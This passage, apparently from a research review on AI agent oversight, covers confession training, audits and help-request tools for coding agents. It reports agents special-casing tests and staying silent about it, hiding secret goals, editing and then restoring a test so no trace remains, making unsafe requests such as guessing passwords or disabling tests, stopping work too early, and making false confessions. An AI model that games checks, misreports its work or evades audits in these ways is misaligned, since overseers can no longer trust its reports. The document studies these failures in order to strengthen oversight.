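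Barak and colleagues also compared confessions from before and after a newer round of training. Training changed little when the model had behaved well, but made it more likely to name a specific failure instead of expressing uncertainty when it had misbehaved. A monitor did not consistently do better with confessions than with written reasoning, and in many tests it did worse. Some of those tests measured the influence of things like hints rather than wrongdoing, so they suited confessions poorly. Because a confession follows a fixed structure, it may also leave out problems that nobody thought to ask about.

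Training a model to make small admissions can lead it to make larger ones. *Spilling the Beans* (Li, Phuong and Tan, 2025) trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short exchanges in which it answered a factual question, sometimes wrongly, and then truthfully said whether the answer was correct. The model was then given long tasks with a secret goal, such as booking only American Airlines flights even when those cost far more, and told to keep the goal confidential. Questioning the trained model identified the runs with secret goals almost perfectly (F1 of 0.98), while the original model always denied having one. False admissions stayed at 0–1%. The trained model pursued its secret goals as successfully as before. The result may not extend to ordinary shortcuts, because the secret goals were written in the model's instructions and a habit of special-casing tests would not be.

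Confession training changes the same weights the model uses for its main task, which could harm performance. *Split Personality Training* (2026) avoids this by putting the honest reporter in a separate set of weights that is switched off while the model does the main task.

Some models will admit a shortcut when asked, without special training. When Ghosh asked for a final report after the code had passed, the models named the special case in all 55 of their cheats. Without that request, Sonnet and Opus mentioned none of their 52. In Ozer and Nti's tasks, where agents wrote a report when submitting their work, only 30% of the reports on cheating explained the problem clearly. The figure was 84% for Kimi K3 and zero for Gemini 3.6 Flash. The two studies differed in both the models they used and the timing of the report. Ghosh's agents had already passed, so an admission could no longer make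 them fail the task.

### An acceptable way to fail

For an agent, saying "I could not do this" is usually better than submitting a fake repair and confessing. At an audit risk of 60%, the silent shortcut nets 0.24. A credit of 0.40 for declining would exceed that but still be less than honest work nets on the hard task. On a task where honest work nets only 0.30, however, the same credit would make the agent give up on a repair it might have managed. Bottman and Oblomkov's experiments showed the same danger when an unchecked answer such as "I don't know" earns too much. Their "generous, then cut" schedule is one way to build skill before relying on a smaller reward for honest attempts.

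Instructions can help as well. Ozer and Nti told agents that the specification takes priority over a test that contradicts it, and that reporting the conflict is acceptable. Without this instruction, five of their seven models had cheated in 88% of comparable runs. With it, none of the seven cheated in 280 runs, and the agents reported the conflict in 279. The instruction told agents what to do and also gave them permission to fail, so the experiment can't show which mattered more. It also described the exact conflict they would meet, and nobody can anticipate every conflict in real work.

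A more general option is a tool for requesting help. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave eight models software repairs with deliberate obstacles, such as a source folder that the agent could read but not edit. Even without the tool, agents could finish and mark their work as unverified. Where the obstacle required outside help, adding the tool and instructions for using it cut the share of runs that used up all 80 steps from 34.0% to 6.7%. After agents had enough evidence that they were stuck, they made unsafe requests, such as guessing passwords or disabling tests, in 0.68% of runs, down from 3.89%.

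The tool also led some agents to stop too soon. In ten runs, an agent handed over the task without a patch even though the fault would have cleared after two failed calls. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026) found a similar trade-off. Agents told to check whether a bug still existed before editing left correct code alone more often, but they also left some broken code unfixed. A developer who rewards agents for declining tasks should therefore include some that look blocked but are not.

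### When an admission is worth little

Models sometimes confess to things they have not done. In *Did you lie?* (2026), an ordinary Llama model with 70 billion parameters falsely admitted to four traits, including inventing citations, on 17.5–20% of the relevant questions. Two Qwen models did so on at most 2.5%. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) describes a harmless control model that confessed to specific, sinister-sounding goals that nobody had trained into it.

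Suppose 50 of an agent's 1,000 patches contain shortcuts and the agent admits to all 50. If it also falsely admits to shortcuts in 20% of the other 950 patches, only 21% of its admissions are true. If it does so in 2.5% of them, 68% are true.

Rewarding admissions could make this worse. An agent that thinks its honest patch has a 30% chance of passing would expect more credit from falsely confessing to a shortcut, which earns 0.40. The overseer should therefore verify an admission before giving credit for it. This often takes less work than a full audit because the overseer knows what to test. For the shipping bug, one run with a 30-kilogram parcel is enough.

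An agent can also learn to add "this may only handle the tested cases" to every report. The caveat would never be false, but it wouldn't help the overseer decide which patches to reject. Requiring a structured format doesn't necessarily help. *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied* (2026) found that a structured self-report, which a model wrote together with its answer, mirrored the answer's prose. Vague wording can also hide a shortcut. In one of Ozer and Nti's runs, GPT-5.6 Sol described a deliberately wrong temperature conversion as a "calibration expectation". Scoring confessions for specific, accurate claims discourages such wording, provided the judge recognises it.

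The judge may have the same weaknesses as the other checks. In the worked example, adding a second audit that catches 30% of shortcuts deters the agent only if the two audits miss shortcuts independently. If both miss the same ones, together they still catch only 30%, and the agent again does better by taking the shortcut. Training can make this worse, because a model that learns from even a strong checker will drift towards whatever that checker consistently misses.

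Using different kinds of evidence helps overseers catch shortcuts. In Ghosh's main study, a language model judge caught all 55 cheats, while fixed rules applied to a protected log caught 27. But the log also showed three runs in which Sonnet edited a test, ran it and then restored it, leaving no trace in the final files. The judge was itself a Claude model, like the agents it judged, so its perfect score may not carry over to subtler cheats. Developers could keep one strong check out of training and use it only to measure how many shortcuts the other checks miss.
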